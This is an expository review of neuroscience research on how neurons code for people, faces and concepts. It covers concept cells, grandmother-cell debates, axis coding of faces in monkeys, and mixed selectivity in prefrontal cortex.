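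Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) replied to Bowers's 2009 review in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, objecting that the distinction between distributed, localist and grandmother-cell codes is hard to apply to real data. They regard these codes as points on one continuum and would rather measure sparseness. They also expect distributed codes in primary sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones in higher areas. Measurement is clearly useful, and most of what we know about these cells comes from it. But a measure of sparseness can't replace the distinction, because how many things a cell responds to doesn't determine how many it stands for.

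### Graded or all-or-none

Bowers's definition leads to a testable prediction. If a cell stands for one person and merely responds to others, it should respond most strongly to that person. Six presentations of each picture are too few to compare responses reliably, so Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, used 30. They recorded 450 units in six patients in Argentina and showed three pictures of each person, along with the written and spoken name. Thirty-five units responded, seven of them to more than one person or thing.

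Responses were nearly all-or-none. Most stimuli that drove a unit drove it about equally, and most others left it at baseline. When two pictures of the same person both evoked a response, the responses differed significantly in strength in only 20 per cent of cases and in timing in 8 per cent. Only 7 of the 35 units had spike counts from which a decoder (a program that guesses the stimulus) could tell which of the effective pictures the patient had seen. Responses to a picture and to the written name differed more often, in strength in 35 per cent of cases and in timing in 44 per cent.

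Rey and colleagues then looked at units from an earlier experiment that had responded to pictures of different people or things. Among 208 pairs of such pictures, the strength of the response differed significantly in only 14 per cent. This is awkward for Bowers, because a threshold can't pick out the one thing a cell stands for if the cell responds equally to two. The Oprah Winfrey neuron would then be an exception. (A non-significant difference after about 30 trials doesn't prove that two responses are equal, so small differences could remain.)

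The researchers conclude that because one such cell responds to several people, you can't tell from it alone which of them the patient is looking at, but you can from the whole group of active cells. They estimate that a second picture of the same person activates about 80 per cent of the same cells, the person's name about 40 per cent, a closely associated person about 4 per cent and an unrelated person less than 1 per cent. This would be a sparse distributed code in which the patterns for different people hardly overlap.

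### How many pictures it would take

The recordings rule out a dense code for people and objects in this region, since the responsive cells would then fire for around half the pictures. They also make it very unlikely that most of these cells are grandmother cells, with an equal number for each familiar thing. It is much harder to find out whether a minority of them are grandmother cells.

Suppose you have found a cell that responds to Aniston and want to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that it responds to 0.5 per cent of other things. You would have to show about 600 more things without getting a response. At the usual pace of 100 pictures in half an hour, this takes three hours, and recording conditions can change within a few hours. For a share of 0.1 per cent, you would need about 3,000 things and 15 hours. (The same sampling problem arises with artificial networks, but a researcher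 can show those millions of inputs.)

Even a cell that passed this test might only be one part of a pattern that represents Aniston. Bowers could test his letter units by removing them and seeing which words the network got wrong. The human experiments only recorded neurons, and if a picture activates millions of them, losing one would probably have no measurable effect.

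## What makes a concept cell fire?

Some concept cells respond to more than one person or thing, as 7 of the 35 responsive units did in Rey's 2020 experiment, and researchers disagree about why. The patient might associate them, or they might look alike. The cell might also fire whenever the patient thinks of one particular person, regardless of what is on the screen. This last explanation is compatible with the localist hypothesis, because a cell that stands for Jennifer Aniston could respond to a co-star who reminds the patient of her.

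### Learning a pair

Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, favour association. They describe a neuron that responded to Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her in the series *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another fired to photographs of Mr. T, to his written name and to Dolph Lundgren. Both men acted in *Rocky* films, but the neuron didn't respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. There was also a neuron that responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*

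Nielsen doesn't look like an aeroplane, so visual similarity probably doesn't explain that neuron's responses. But examples like these are weak evidence for association, because the researchers looked for the link after seeing the responses. Most pairs of famous actors have something in common, and it is unclear why an association through the *Rocky* films would leave out Stallone.

Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, avoided this problem by creating the associations themselves. In 14 patients, they looked for pictures that made a neuron fire and paired each with one that didn't, always matching a person or animal with a landmark. They made a composite photograph of each pair, such as a member of the patient's family in front of the Eiffel Tower. The patients then had to learn which person or animal was at which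 landmark. The experiment took about half an hour.

One hippocampal neuron fired at 13.1 spikes per second when a patient saw a picture of a family member, and at 3.6, about its baseline, when the patient saw a picture of the Eiffel Tower. The patient learned to associate the two after seeing a composite picture of them once. After that, the neuron fired at 7.6 spikes per second to the tower alone, while its average response to pictures of other landmarks fell.

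Of 613 units, 51 responded to a picture before learning, and 21 of those began to fire selectively to the picture newly paired with it, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The change was abrupt and came at about the time the patient learned the pair. Of the 562 units that had responded to nothing beforehand, only 12 gained a response, fewer than the 28 expected by chance. Learning seems to have widened the tuning of cells that already responded to one half of the pair, without recruiting new ones.

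Arruda and Quian Quiroga explain such results with partly overlapping groups of cells, or assemblies. Each person or place has its own assembly, and when someone learns that two of them go together, some cells become part of both assemblies. If a picture activates 5 million of the region's billion neurons, as Waydo and colleagues estimated, two unrelated assemblies would share about 0.5 per cent of their cells by chance, or roughly 25,000. Rey's group estimated a 4 per cent overlap for closely associated people, which would be about 200,000 cells, still few enough to leave the two patterns easy to tell apart.

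But 21 out of 51 is 41 per cent, ten times the overlap for people whom patients had associated for years. Perhaps most of the new responses fade after the experiment. Some may not be changes in tuning, since a patient who sees the Eiffel Tower may think of the relative, and this thought could activate the cells that respond to the relative. According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, the timing of the new response was statistically indistinguishable from that of the original one in about half the cases, which points to a real change in tuning. In the other half, recall could explain the new response.

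### Firing to an absent thing

Concept cells can fire to something the patient is only thinking about. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 12 patients read a question such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", saw two pictures one after the other, and chose between them. One neuron responded to a picture of a tie. When a strawberry followed the tie, the neuron fired to that too, but with a delay.

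Two control tasks showed that this depended on the comparison. The neuron didn't fire to the strawberry when the patient only counted red crosses between the pictures, or when the patient compared both pictures with something else named in the question. But when the question named the tie, the neuron fired to both pictures that followed, though neither showed a tie. Of 61 concept neurons, 33 responded to other pictures when the patient had to compare them with the neuron's preferred picture. These responses came about 400 milliseconds later than responses to the preferred picture itself. Bausch and colleagues detected no such effect for the question "Brighter?", which patients could answer without thinking about what the pictures showed.

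A localist can reasonably say that this neuron stands for the tie throughout and that the strawberry is irrelevant. The same argument could apply to the slower half of the responses that Ison and colleagues found. It works less well for the faster half, where the cell responded as quickly to the second picture as to the first.

### Regions of a visual feature space

A competing account starts from appearance. Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, propose that a cell in the amygdala or hippocampus responds to a region in a space of visual features, much as a cell in the visual cortex responds to a region of the visual field. They recorded 1,204 neurons in 15 patients and looked for such regions as follows:

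1. Show the patient 500 photographs, ten for each of 50 kinds of object.
2. Give the same photographs to ResNet, an artificial network trained to recognise objects, and record the activity of its last convolutional layer.
3. Compress those activities to two numbers per photograph with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar items close together. This gives a map on which each photograph is a point.
4. Weight each point by how strongly the neuron responded to that photograph, then smooth the result.
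5. Repeat this 1,000 times with the responses shuffled, and mark any sufficiently large area where the real map is significantly higher than the shuffled ones.

Of the 874 neurons that fired often enough to analyse, 89 had such a region, which covered on average about 22 photographs from five categories. Eighty-two neurons responded to several categories of object, and for 45 of these the categories lay within a single region. A cell that seems to respond to several things may therefore be responding to one thing that the experimenters split into several categories.

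One photograph belonged to the category "apple" but showed an indoor scene, and the network's features placed it near the photographs of chairs. A neuron that responded to chairs also responded to this photograph, so its response matched the features rather than the label.

At the 5 per cent chance level that the researchers use, about 44 of the 874 neurons would appear to have a region by accident, so the 89 they found are less impressive than they look. However, the researchers found the same kind of code in three further experiments. Visual similarity also doesn't explain why 37 of the 82 neurons responded to categories in separate parts of the map, though association might.

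*Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines where the features come from. The researchers recorded from the ventral temporal cortex, which lies on the underside of the temporal lobe and processes visual input before it reaches the hippocampus. They used field recordings, which reflect the average firing of many neurons near an electrode. In the fusiform gyrus, part of this cortex, about 40 per cent of the channels that responded to pictures had an axis code like that of monkey face cells. Their response rose steadily along some direction in feature space, for instance from natural to artificial objects. The amygdala and hippocampus showed little axis coding. When the researchers built a feature space from the responses of the ventral temporal cortex instead of from an artificial network, single neurons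 in the medial temporal lobe again responded to regions of it. They suggest that this is how the brain turns a dense code for features into a sparse code for objects.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga raised several objections to region coding in May 2026. They aimed these at a related study of faces by the same group, which had found that cells respond to regions of a face space:

- Each face appeared only once, and a response had to exceed the baseline by only two standard deviations, so many responses could be false positives.
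- The regions had arbitrary, convoluted shapes, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside.
- Cells that responded to a single person did so after 438 milliseconds, which is too late for visual perception and suggests memory.
- Faces that lie close together in the space may also belong to people who are related in some other way.

The complaint about single presentations is weaker against the study of objects, because its region test pools the responses to neighbouring photographs and doesn't depend on any single response being reliable. The study used an even lower threshold, 1.5 standard deviations, but applied it to whole categories, and only in neurons whose responses already differed significantly between categories.

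Parts of the 2026 study bear on the objections, though it came out three months before them. The study built the space from brain activity, which makes it less likely that the regions are a quirk of one artificial network. It also found that field activity in the hippocampus and amygdala begins 150 to 160 milliseconds after a picture appears. This shows that visual signals arrive early, but not that the selective cells fire then.

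The last objection is the hardest to answer, because things that look alike are often related in meaning. ResNet also learned its features by sorting photographs into categories, so its "visual" space already reflects what things are. Cao and colleagues now say that the objects in a region share "perceptual and conceptual" similarities, which brings the two accounts closer. The accounts still differ over the Eiffel Tower, because half an hour of learning shouldn't move it next to a family member in any space of general features.

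Written names offer another test, since a name shares no visual features with a face. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, of which only 86 also responded to the written name. In the hippocampus and amygdala alone, 71 of 191 did. A visual account could therefore explain many picture-selective cells without explaining the ones that also respond to names, which best fit the term "concept cell".

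### The same person in two stories

If a cell stands for a person, it should respond to that person in any situation. Hippocampal neurons in rodents and monkeys tend to change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. To test whether human neurons do the same, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, taught nine patients short stories. Each session used two people (or places), with two stories about each. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets the actor Jackie Chan. The patients went through the four stories and retold them 10 to 15 times.

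Of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 responded more to one person or place than to the other. Only one of those 33 responded differently in the two stories. The researchers could follow 22 of them during the retelling, and none responded differently then. Among the other 704 units, none responded differently to the two stories while the patients were learning them, and fewer than 1 per cent did during the retelling. A decoder that used every unit in a session identified the person 84 per cent of the time but the story only 46 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Where the researchers found no significant difference between the stories, the responses were statistically equivalent in at least 95 per cent of cases.

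The tie neuron doesn't contradict this. It responded to the tie in every task, but its response to the strawberry depended on whether the patient had to think about the tie while looking at something else.

The patients did remember which story was which, so some neurons must carry that information. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found candidates when they used the picture-comparison task again, with 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. The responses of 597 neurons depended on the picture and those of 200 on the question. One neuron, for example, fired to every picture if the trial had begun with "Older?". Only 73 neurons belonged to both groups. Fifty neurons, some of them also in these groups, were conjunctive, meaning that their responses depended on the particular combination of picture and question. One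 of them fired to a train only after "Brighter?". Chance would produce about three conjunctive neurons, so they do exist, but they made up just 1.6 per cent of the total.

The question affected 12 per cent of the picture neurons, whereas the story in Rey's experiment affected 3 per cent of cells. Chance may explain part of the gap, because if the true share were 12 per cent, a sample of 33 cells would still include at most one affected cell about 8 per cent of the time. A question also changes what the patient does with a picture, while the story is only background to it.

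This arrangement resembles Thorpe's semi-local code, with pictures and questions in place of shapes and colours. It generalises well. A decoder trained to identify the question from the activity during some pictures was right 76 per cent of the time for other pictures, against 20 per cent by guessing. But the brain has to link each picture to its question by some other means. Bausch and colleagues think the connections between the two groups provide this link, because picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex came to fire about 40 milliseconds before question neurons in the hippocampus, and this continued after the task ended. The evidence comes from only 40 pairs of neurons, and the effect was significant in three of six sessions.

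Niediek and colleagues found a similar division between a story's contents and its order. Their patients learned a story made from up to 12 pictures that had activated their neurons, then slept. Concept cells for things in the story fired together again during deep sleep, but not in the story's order.

Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, arguing that some neurons are specific to one episode. Arruda and Quian Quiroga doubt the evidence because the experiments compared learning with recall on a single trial and didn't include two memories of the same person. A patient could therefore have thought of the same person during both learning and recall. Rey's stories were designed to separate these possibilities, and the results favour neurons that code people rather than episodes.

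### Word meaning across many neurons

Most of these experiments used a few pictures chosen because some cell responded to them. Speech is a harder test because it contains thousands of words that were not selected this way. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from the left prefrontal cortex, well away from the hippocampus, in 13 people who listened to sentences while awake during brain surgery. The researchers grouped the words into nine domains, such as food, animals and actions.

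Of 287 neurons, 48 were selective for the meaning of words. In one set of recordings, 16 of the 19 selective neurons responded to a single domain. Their selectivity averaged only 0.32, though, on a scale where 1 means that a neuron responds to one domain and nothing else, as in a strictly localist code. Their responses to other domains were presumably too weak to reach significance. When people heard the same words in random order, selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19 in the nine neurons tested, so these neurons apparently respond to what a word means in its sentence.

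*A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that patterns of activity across many hippocampal neurons represent the meaning of words in a story. Words with similar meanings evoke similar patterns, while each neuron responds to words from several unrelated categories. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes a larger analysis of this kind, with 498 neurons from 15 patients who listened to 47 minutes of podcasts. Yan and Hayden sorted the neurons' activity into 13 shared patterns. The words that drove each pattern most were closer in meaning than chance would predict for only one pattern, and further apart than chance would predict for four.

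The average neuron scored 0.37 for lifetime sparseness, where 1 means firing to only one word. The usual conversion gives an *a* of about 0.63, close to the 0.65 that Rolls and Tovee found in monkeys. Simulated concept cells were much more selective. Single neurons also changed their tuning from one story to the next in all 15 patients, and about a quarter of the neurons appeared to respond to words only when the analysis let the response depend on the preceding words.

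This looks like a flat contradiction of the work on concept cells, but the two methods pick out different things. Yan and Hayden analysed all the neurons they recorded, including many with weak, graded responses, and Magyar and Collins had already warned that such responses dominate this measure of sparseness. Some of the tuning results also rest on a model that predicted each neuron's response to 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients never heard. (The researchers checked that a different model gave the same results.)

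Concept cells could easily have gone undetected in these recordings. They made up 6 per cent of the units that Niediek and colleagues recorded. At that rate, about 30 of the 498 units here would be concept cells, and the podcasts may never have mentioned the people and things they respond to. Yan and Hayden don't reject concept cells. They suggest that dedicated and distributed responses lie on one continuum, and that isolated pictures favour dedicated responses while natural speech favours distributed ones.

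Researchers can test what makes a concept cell fire by identifying the cell with pictures and then recording it while the person processes language. Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues did something close to this in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, and found that cells selective for a particular person fire again when a pronoun such as "she" refers to that person. The word "she" can refer to any woman, so these cells were responding to the person the sentence was about.

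## Do face cells stand for faces or for features of faces?

Neurons that prefer faces are common in the monkey's temporal lobe. In some areas they make up as much as 20 per cent of the neurons that respond to pictures. On a localist account, each of them might stand for one face. Alternatively, each might measure some feature, such as the width of the face, and only their combined activity would identify a person.

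### Broad tuning in the early recordings

In 1985, Baylis, Rolls and Leonard tested 44 face cells with a set of five faces. Thirty-four of the cells responded differently to different faces, but most of these responded to more than one.

*Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex* (Rolls and Tovee, 1995) reports recordings from 14 face cells. One fired at 20 spikes per second with nothing on the screen. Faces raised its rate by 27 on average, while other pictures lowered it by 3. Two faces raised its rate very strongly, some raised it moderately, and some lowered it.

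Over the faces alone, the average *a* was 0.82, or 0.60 after subtracting the spontaneous firing rate, where 1 means an equal response to every picture. The values over all 68 pictures were lower (0.65 and 0.33) because these neurons mostly did not respond to pictures without faces. The average neuron provided 0.39 bits of information about which of 20 faces the monkey had seen, about a tenth of the 4.3 bits needed to tell them apart.

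These samples were biased against localist cells. The experimenters kept only neurons that responded to a face in their set, so they would have excluded any cell that stood for a face outside it.

The best-known exception to the broad tuning is the one neuron in 850 that responded strongly to just one of 27 faces. But Young and Yamane (1992), in *Sparse population coding of faces in the inferotemporal cortex*, concluded that the population of neurons carries the information. This information related to the physical properties of the faces in the anterior inferotemporal cortex, and to other aspects, such as their familiarity, in the superior temporal polysensory area.

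### A space of faces

Brain scans of monkeys show several small regions, called face patches, that respond much more to faces than to other objects. Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao found in 2010 that some cells in AM, apparently the last of these patches in the processing hierarchy, responded to the faces of only a few people, whichever way the head was turned. These were probably the best candidates in the visual cortex for cells that stand for individual people.

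Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, tested this by describing faces as points in a space with 50 dimensions. They built it as follows:

1. Mark 58 landmarks on each of 200 photographed faces. Their positions describe the shape of the face.
2. Warp each photograph until its landmarks sit at the average positions. What still differs between the photographs is appearance, such as the brightness of the eyes and hair.
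3. Find the directions in which the faces vary most, and keep 25 for shape and 25 for appearance.
4. Pick 2,000 random points in this space and draw the face at each one.

Two monkeys saw each face three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time. The researchers recorded 205 cells, 99 of them in AM and 106 in patches at an earlier stage. For each cell, they averaged all the faces, weighting each by the number of spikes it evoked. A line from the average face towards this weighted average is the cell's preferred axis. Firing rose steadily along the axis, so that roughly

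$$r = c_0 + c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + \dots + c_{50} f_{50},$$

where $r$ is the firing rate, the $f$'s are the coordinates of the face and the $c$'s are fixed for each cell. The average cell was significantly tuned to about six of the 50 dimensions. Cells in the earlier patches depended mostly on shape, and cells in AM mostly on appearance.

If firing rates are weighted sums of features, you can work backwards from rates to features. Chang and Tsao fitted this calculation on 1,999 faces and used it to reconstruct the remaining one. With all 205 cells, the reconstruction was closer to the right face than to any of 39 others about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent by guessing. They also asked 78 people which of two faces a reconstruction resembled. People chose correctly 88 per cent of the time when the wrong face was random, and 70 per cent when it was the closest match among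 39.

This impressive result isn't evidence against cells tuned to individual faces, because in one of the researchers' own simulations, a population of such cells also contained nearly linear information about the features.

### Axis cells and exemplar cells

An exemplar cell responds most to one particular face, and its response falls as faces get further from that one. To compare it with an axis cell, suppose faces vary in only two ways, $x$ and $y$, with the average face at (0, 0) and Anna's face at (2, 0). The axis cell fires at $10 + 5x$ spikes per second. The exemplar cell fires at $20 - 5d$, where $d$ is the distance between the face shown and Anna's. Neither rate can go below zero.

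| Face | Position | Axis cell | Exemplar cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's opposite | (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Average face | (0, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Anna | (2, 0) | 20 | 20 |
| Caricature of Anna | (4, 0) | 30 | 10 |
| Different from Anna in $y$ only | (2, 2) | 20 | 10 |
| Very different from Anna in $y$ only | (2, 4) | 20 | 0 |

The two cells can be told apart only by their responses to the last two faces. These faces differ from Anna only at right angles to the axis, so an axis cell responds to them exactly as it does to her, however little they look like her. Chang and Tsao call such faces metamers, by analogy with different mixtures of light that look like the same colour.

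In AM, a cell's firing hardly changed when faces varied at right angles to its preferred axis, whereas simulated exemplar cells with the same noise and selectivity showed a clear peak. For 22 cells, the researchers found the axis during the recording and then drew 144 new faces for each cell, on a grid like the one in the table. Firing varied only 8.5 per cent as much along the main perpendicular direction as along the preferred axis. In another test, with 32 cells and 100 faces not used to fit the models, the axis model explained 57 per cent of the variance in firing and the exemplar model 42 per cent. Noise limited any model to about 71 per cent.

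The exemplar model could still account for these cells if they were tuned to extremely distant faces. A small part of a very large sphere is nearly flat, so such cells would behave like axis cells. The fit only allowed exemplars up to twice as far out as the average real face. But nobody has a face further out than that, so a cell tuned to one couldn't stand for a person.

Some AM cells had seemed to respond to only a few people. Some cells did respond sparsely to the artificial faces, but their responses also barely changed when faces varied at right angles to their axes. They fired only when a face was far along the axis. Suppose a cell fires only to faces more than two standard deviations above the mean on its axis. If faces follow a bell curve, it responds to 2.3 per cent of them, or about 46 of the 2,000, and these can look very different from each other. If this cell is shown 27 faces,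 as in Young and Yamane's experiment, and responds to any of them, there is a 73 per cent chance that it responds to exactly one. Their famous neuron could therefore have been an axis cell with a high threshold.

Chang and Tsao think axis cells are also more useful than exemplar cells. They simulated a network that had to identify one of 200 faces from the activity of only ten input units. Axis units did better than exemplar units once the faces varied in more than three dimensions. With 200 input units the advantage disappeared, and exemplar units were better in spaces of few dimensions. Axis cells also make it easy to read out other information, such as a person's sex or a change in a familiar face.

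### The monkeys didn't know these people

Chang and Tsao concluded that the face patches contain no detectors for specific individuals. In a commentary in the same issue, Quian Quiroga suggested that this might end the dispute over grandmother cells in the visual cortex.

Bowers thinks the experiment was irrelevant to that dispute because the localist hypothesis concerns only familiar things, so it doesn't predict that a monkey has a cell for a human face it has never seen. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) argue that the field has the same problem, since the main evidence against grandmother cells comes from unfamiliar stimuli.

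Critics of grandmother cells have also objected. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, call the idea of one neuron per face a straw man because researchers had long proposed that populations of cells identify faces. According to Bowers, they also doubt the 50-dimensional space, because a decoder can succeed using cells that the brain doesn't use for the same purpose.

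Bowers is right about familiarity, and Chang and Tsao's paper contains a result that supports him more than he seems to have noticed. They trained an artificial network to recognise 500 people from nine viewpoints. Its last layer had one unit per person, and the most active unit determined its answer. These units are localist by Page's definition, and the 500 people were as familiar as training could make them. Yet when Chang and Tsao tested the units with the 2,000 artificial faces, the axis model explained 80 per cent of the variance in the units' activity, and the exemplar model explained 67.5 per cent.

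In the table, the axis cell can serve as a unit for Anna if no other unit is more active when she appears. It would respond more to a caricature of her, but that doesn't matter if the network never has to identify a caricature. So axis tuning to strangers' faces is compatible with a localist code for familiar ones, at least on Page's weak definition. It is harder to reconcile with Bowers's definition, in which a cell responds most to the person it stands for.

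The study still weakens the localist case, because the sparse AM cells no longer count as evidence for it. Localists can look for evidence at later stages of processing. Chang and Tsao think the face patches measure faces and that explicit identification happens after the inferotemporal cortex, perhaps in cells like the Jennifer Aniston cell. Cao and colleagues proposed a similar step in humans, from coding axes of feature space in the visual cortex to coding regions of it in the medial temporal lobe.

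*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) notes that researchers had examined the axis code only for unfamiliar faces, and compares monkeys' responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces in AM and two other face patches. At long latencies, familiar faces evoked weaker responses on average, but the responses still differed greatly from one familiar face to another. The weaker average doesn't favour either side, because it could mean that familiarity makes each cell respond to fewer faces, which would support the localist view, or just that cells respond less to what they have seen before.

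### Do the features have names?

An axis in face space does not have to correspond to a feature you could name. For instance, the first shape dimension in Chang and Tsao's space changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together. The average cell's dependence on six dimensions may therefore result more from the choice of dimensions than from the cell itself.

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, let an artificial network choose the dimensions instead. Their network, a β-VAE, compresses each image $x$ into at most 50 numbers $z$ and then rebuilds the image from them. Training maximises

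$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the information in $z$, measured by how far the network's distribution $q$ over these numbers departs from a set of independent bell curves $p$. A large β strengthens this penalty, and the network then tends to leave many of the 50 units unused and to use each of the others to represent a separate kind of variation. Researchers call this disentangling.

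The network learned from 2,100 unlabelled photographs of faces. Higgins and colleagues then varied one unit at a time and asked 300 people to choose the best description of what changed from 17 options, such as "age", "smiling" or "none of the above". On average 32 per cent agreed on a label for each of the 11 units, compared with 12 per cent by chance. Agreement ranged from 11 to 70 per cent, so some units had a fairly clear meaning and others hardly any.

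The researchers compared these units with 159 AM neurons from monkeys that had seen the same photographs. They predicted each neuron's firing from a weighted sum of the network's units and measured how concentrated the weights were. A neuron's "alignment" is 1 if a single unit has all the weight, and falls as the weight spreads over more units. Neuron 136, for example, depended mainly on the unit for smiling, and neuron 117 on the one for gender.

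The β-VAE had higher alignment than every alternative tested, including Chang and Tsao's shape and appearance dimensions and a large face-recognition network. Its alignment was as high as that of small groups of the neurons themselves, used in place of the network's units. Across 400 β-VAEs, better disentangling correlated with better alignment at 0.96.

To check that single neurons mattered, Higgins and colleagues replaced them with random weighted averages of all 159 neurons, and alignment dropped sharply. This suggests that individual neurons match the network's features more closely than arbitrary mixtures do. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because averaging removes noise, and many small weights can then show up in the regression that would be missed in a single neuron.

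They also reconstructed 62 new faces from just twelve neurons, matching each unit of the network to one neuron. An ordinary autoencoder needed 30 neurons and a standard VAE 27, although human judges rated the standard VAE's pictures about as highly as the network's.

Only about 10 per cent of the neurons had a single β-VAE unit that accounted for more than half of the variance explained by all 50 shape and appearance dimensions. High alignment means that the usable weight sits on one unit, even if that unit predicts the neuron poorly. The β-VAE also found too few dimensions to describe faces fully. Higgins and colleagues attribute this to the small set of training photographs, which showed only frontal views without strong expressions.

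Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, found that a related network's features predicted human brain scans well and that raters could interpret most of the features. But scans pool the activity of too many neurons to test whether single cells match single features. Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, attribute identity responses to local features, whereas most of Chang and Tsao's dimensions change several parts of the face at once.

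A neuron that responded only to smiling would be localist for that feature but still part of a distributed code for faces, much as the letter units in Bowers's networks were localist for letters but not for words. The evidence supports such selectivity for a single feature in a minority of face cells at most.

Even a cell's axis may not be fixed. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) compares face cells' axes for faces with their axes for other objects, using features from an image-recognition network. The two sets of axes were uncorrelated. The object axes all pointed towards the part of the feature space where faces lie, which would help to detect a face. The face axes were more diverse, which would help to tell faces apart. When a face appeared, a cell's axis at first matched its object axis, then switched after about 100 milliseconds. Chang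 and Tsao counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds after a face appeared, so the single axis they found for each cell probably blends the two codes and mostly reflects the later one.

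## Why do prefrontal neurons respond to mixtures of variables?

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps animals follow rules and hold plans in mind. Its neurons are notoriously hard to label with a single variable. One might fire to a picture of a flower only when the flower comes first in a sequence and the monkey will later have to recall that sequence. Physiologists long tended to set such cells aside and focus on ones they could label. Around 2010, theorists began to argue that these cells matter because they determine what downstream neurons can compute.

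### Pure and mixed selectivity

Suppose a task has two variables, colour ($x = 1$ for blue, 0 for green) and shape ($y = 1$ for square, 0 for diamond). Any neuron's average response to the four combinations has the form

$$r = b + \alpha x + \beta y + \gamma xy.$$

A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one variable, so $\gamma$ and either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ are zero. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to both variables, but their effects add up and $\gamma$ is zero. If $\gamma$ is not zero, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, and its response to colour depends on the shape. For example, a neuron might fire at 3 spikes per second to a green diamond, 7 to a blue diamond, 4 to a green square and 20 to a blue square. Blue adds 4 and square adds 1 to the green diamond's 3, so a linear neuron would fire at 8 to the blue square, and $\gamma$ is the remaining 12.

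Physiologists estimate these numbers by regression. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, for example, fitted each neuron's firing rate without the last term and then tested whether that term was needed.

The last term matters because of the exclusive-or problem. Suppose an animal gets a reward if an object is blue or square, but not both.

| | Colour cell | Shape cell | Conjunction cell | Reward? |
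|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Blue diamond | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Green square | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

A downstream neuron that reads only the colour and shape cells can't pick out the rewarded objects, for the same reason that a unit reading Thorpe's semi-local code couldn't pick out black circles and white triangles. Weights high enough to make it fire for the blue diamond and the green square also make it fire for the blue square. More linear mixed cells wouldn't help, because the downstream neuron can already compute any sum they provide. Adding one conjunction cell does help. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 on the colour, shape and conjunction cells, the sums for the four objects are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so any threshold between 0 and 1 works. The messier neuron with $\gamma = 12$ would also work, since the colour and shape cells can cancel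 the rest of its response.

Theorists describe the difference in terms of dimensionality. Each cell's activity across the four conditions forms a list, which is (0, 1, 0, 1) for the colour cell and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the shape cell. The dimensionality is the largest number of these lists that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Even with the constant list (1, 1, 1, 1) that the threshold provides, pure and linear mixed cells give at most three dimensions, however many cells there are. The conjunction cell adds a fourth, the most that four conditions allow. A readout can then divide the conditions into two groups in all 16 possible ways, compared with 14 without the conjunction cell. With ten two-valued variables, pure and linear mixed cells give at most 11 of 1,024 possible dimensions.

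Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) conclude that a linear readout cannot generate several responses that each depend on multiple variables if the neurons are highly specialised. This is true of neurons specialised for single variables, but four cells that each stand for one combination, as in Thorpe's local code, also have a dimensionality of four. The argument therefore supports nonlinear neurons over pure ones, but it does not support distributed codes over localist ones if the localist units stand for combinations.

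### Dimensionality and errors in monkeys

Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues tested the idea in 2013 on 237 neurons that Melissa Warden and Earl Miller had recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other. In the recognition task, it had to judge whether a second sequence matched the first. In the recall task, three objects appeared on the screen, and it had to look at the two it had seen, in their original order. Two tasks, four possible first objects and three possible second objects make 24 conditions. Pure and linear mixed neurons could provide at most 8 dimensions here: one for the baseline, one for the task and three for each object.

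Counting independent lists directly doesn't work, because noise makes almost any set of measured lists independent. Rigotti and colleagues instead counted how many ways of dividing the conditions into two groups a linear classifier could learn and then apply to trials it hadn't seen. This number grows exponentially with dimensionality, so they could use it to estimate the dimensionality.

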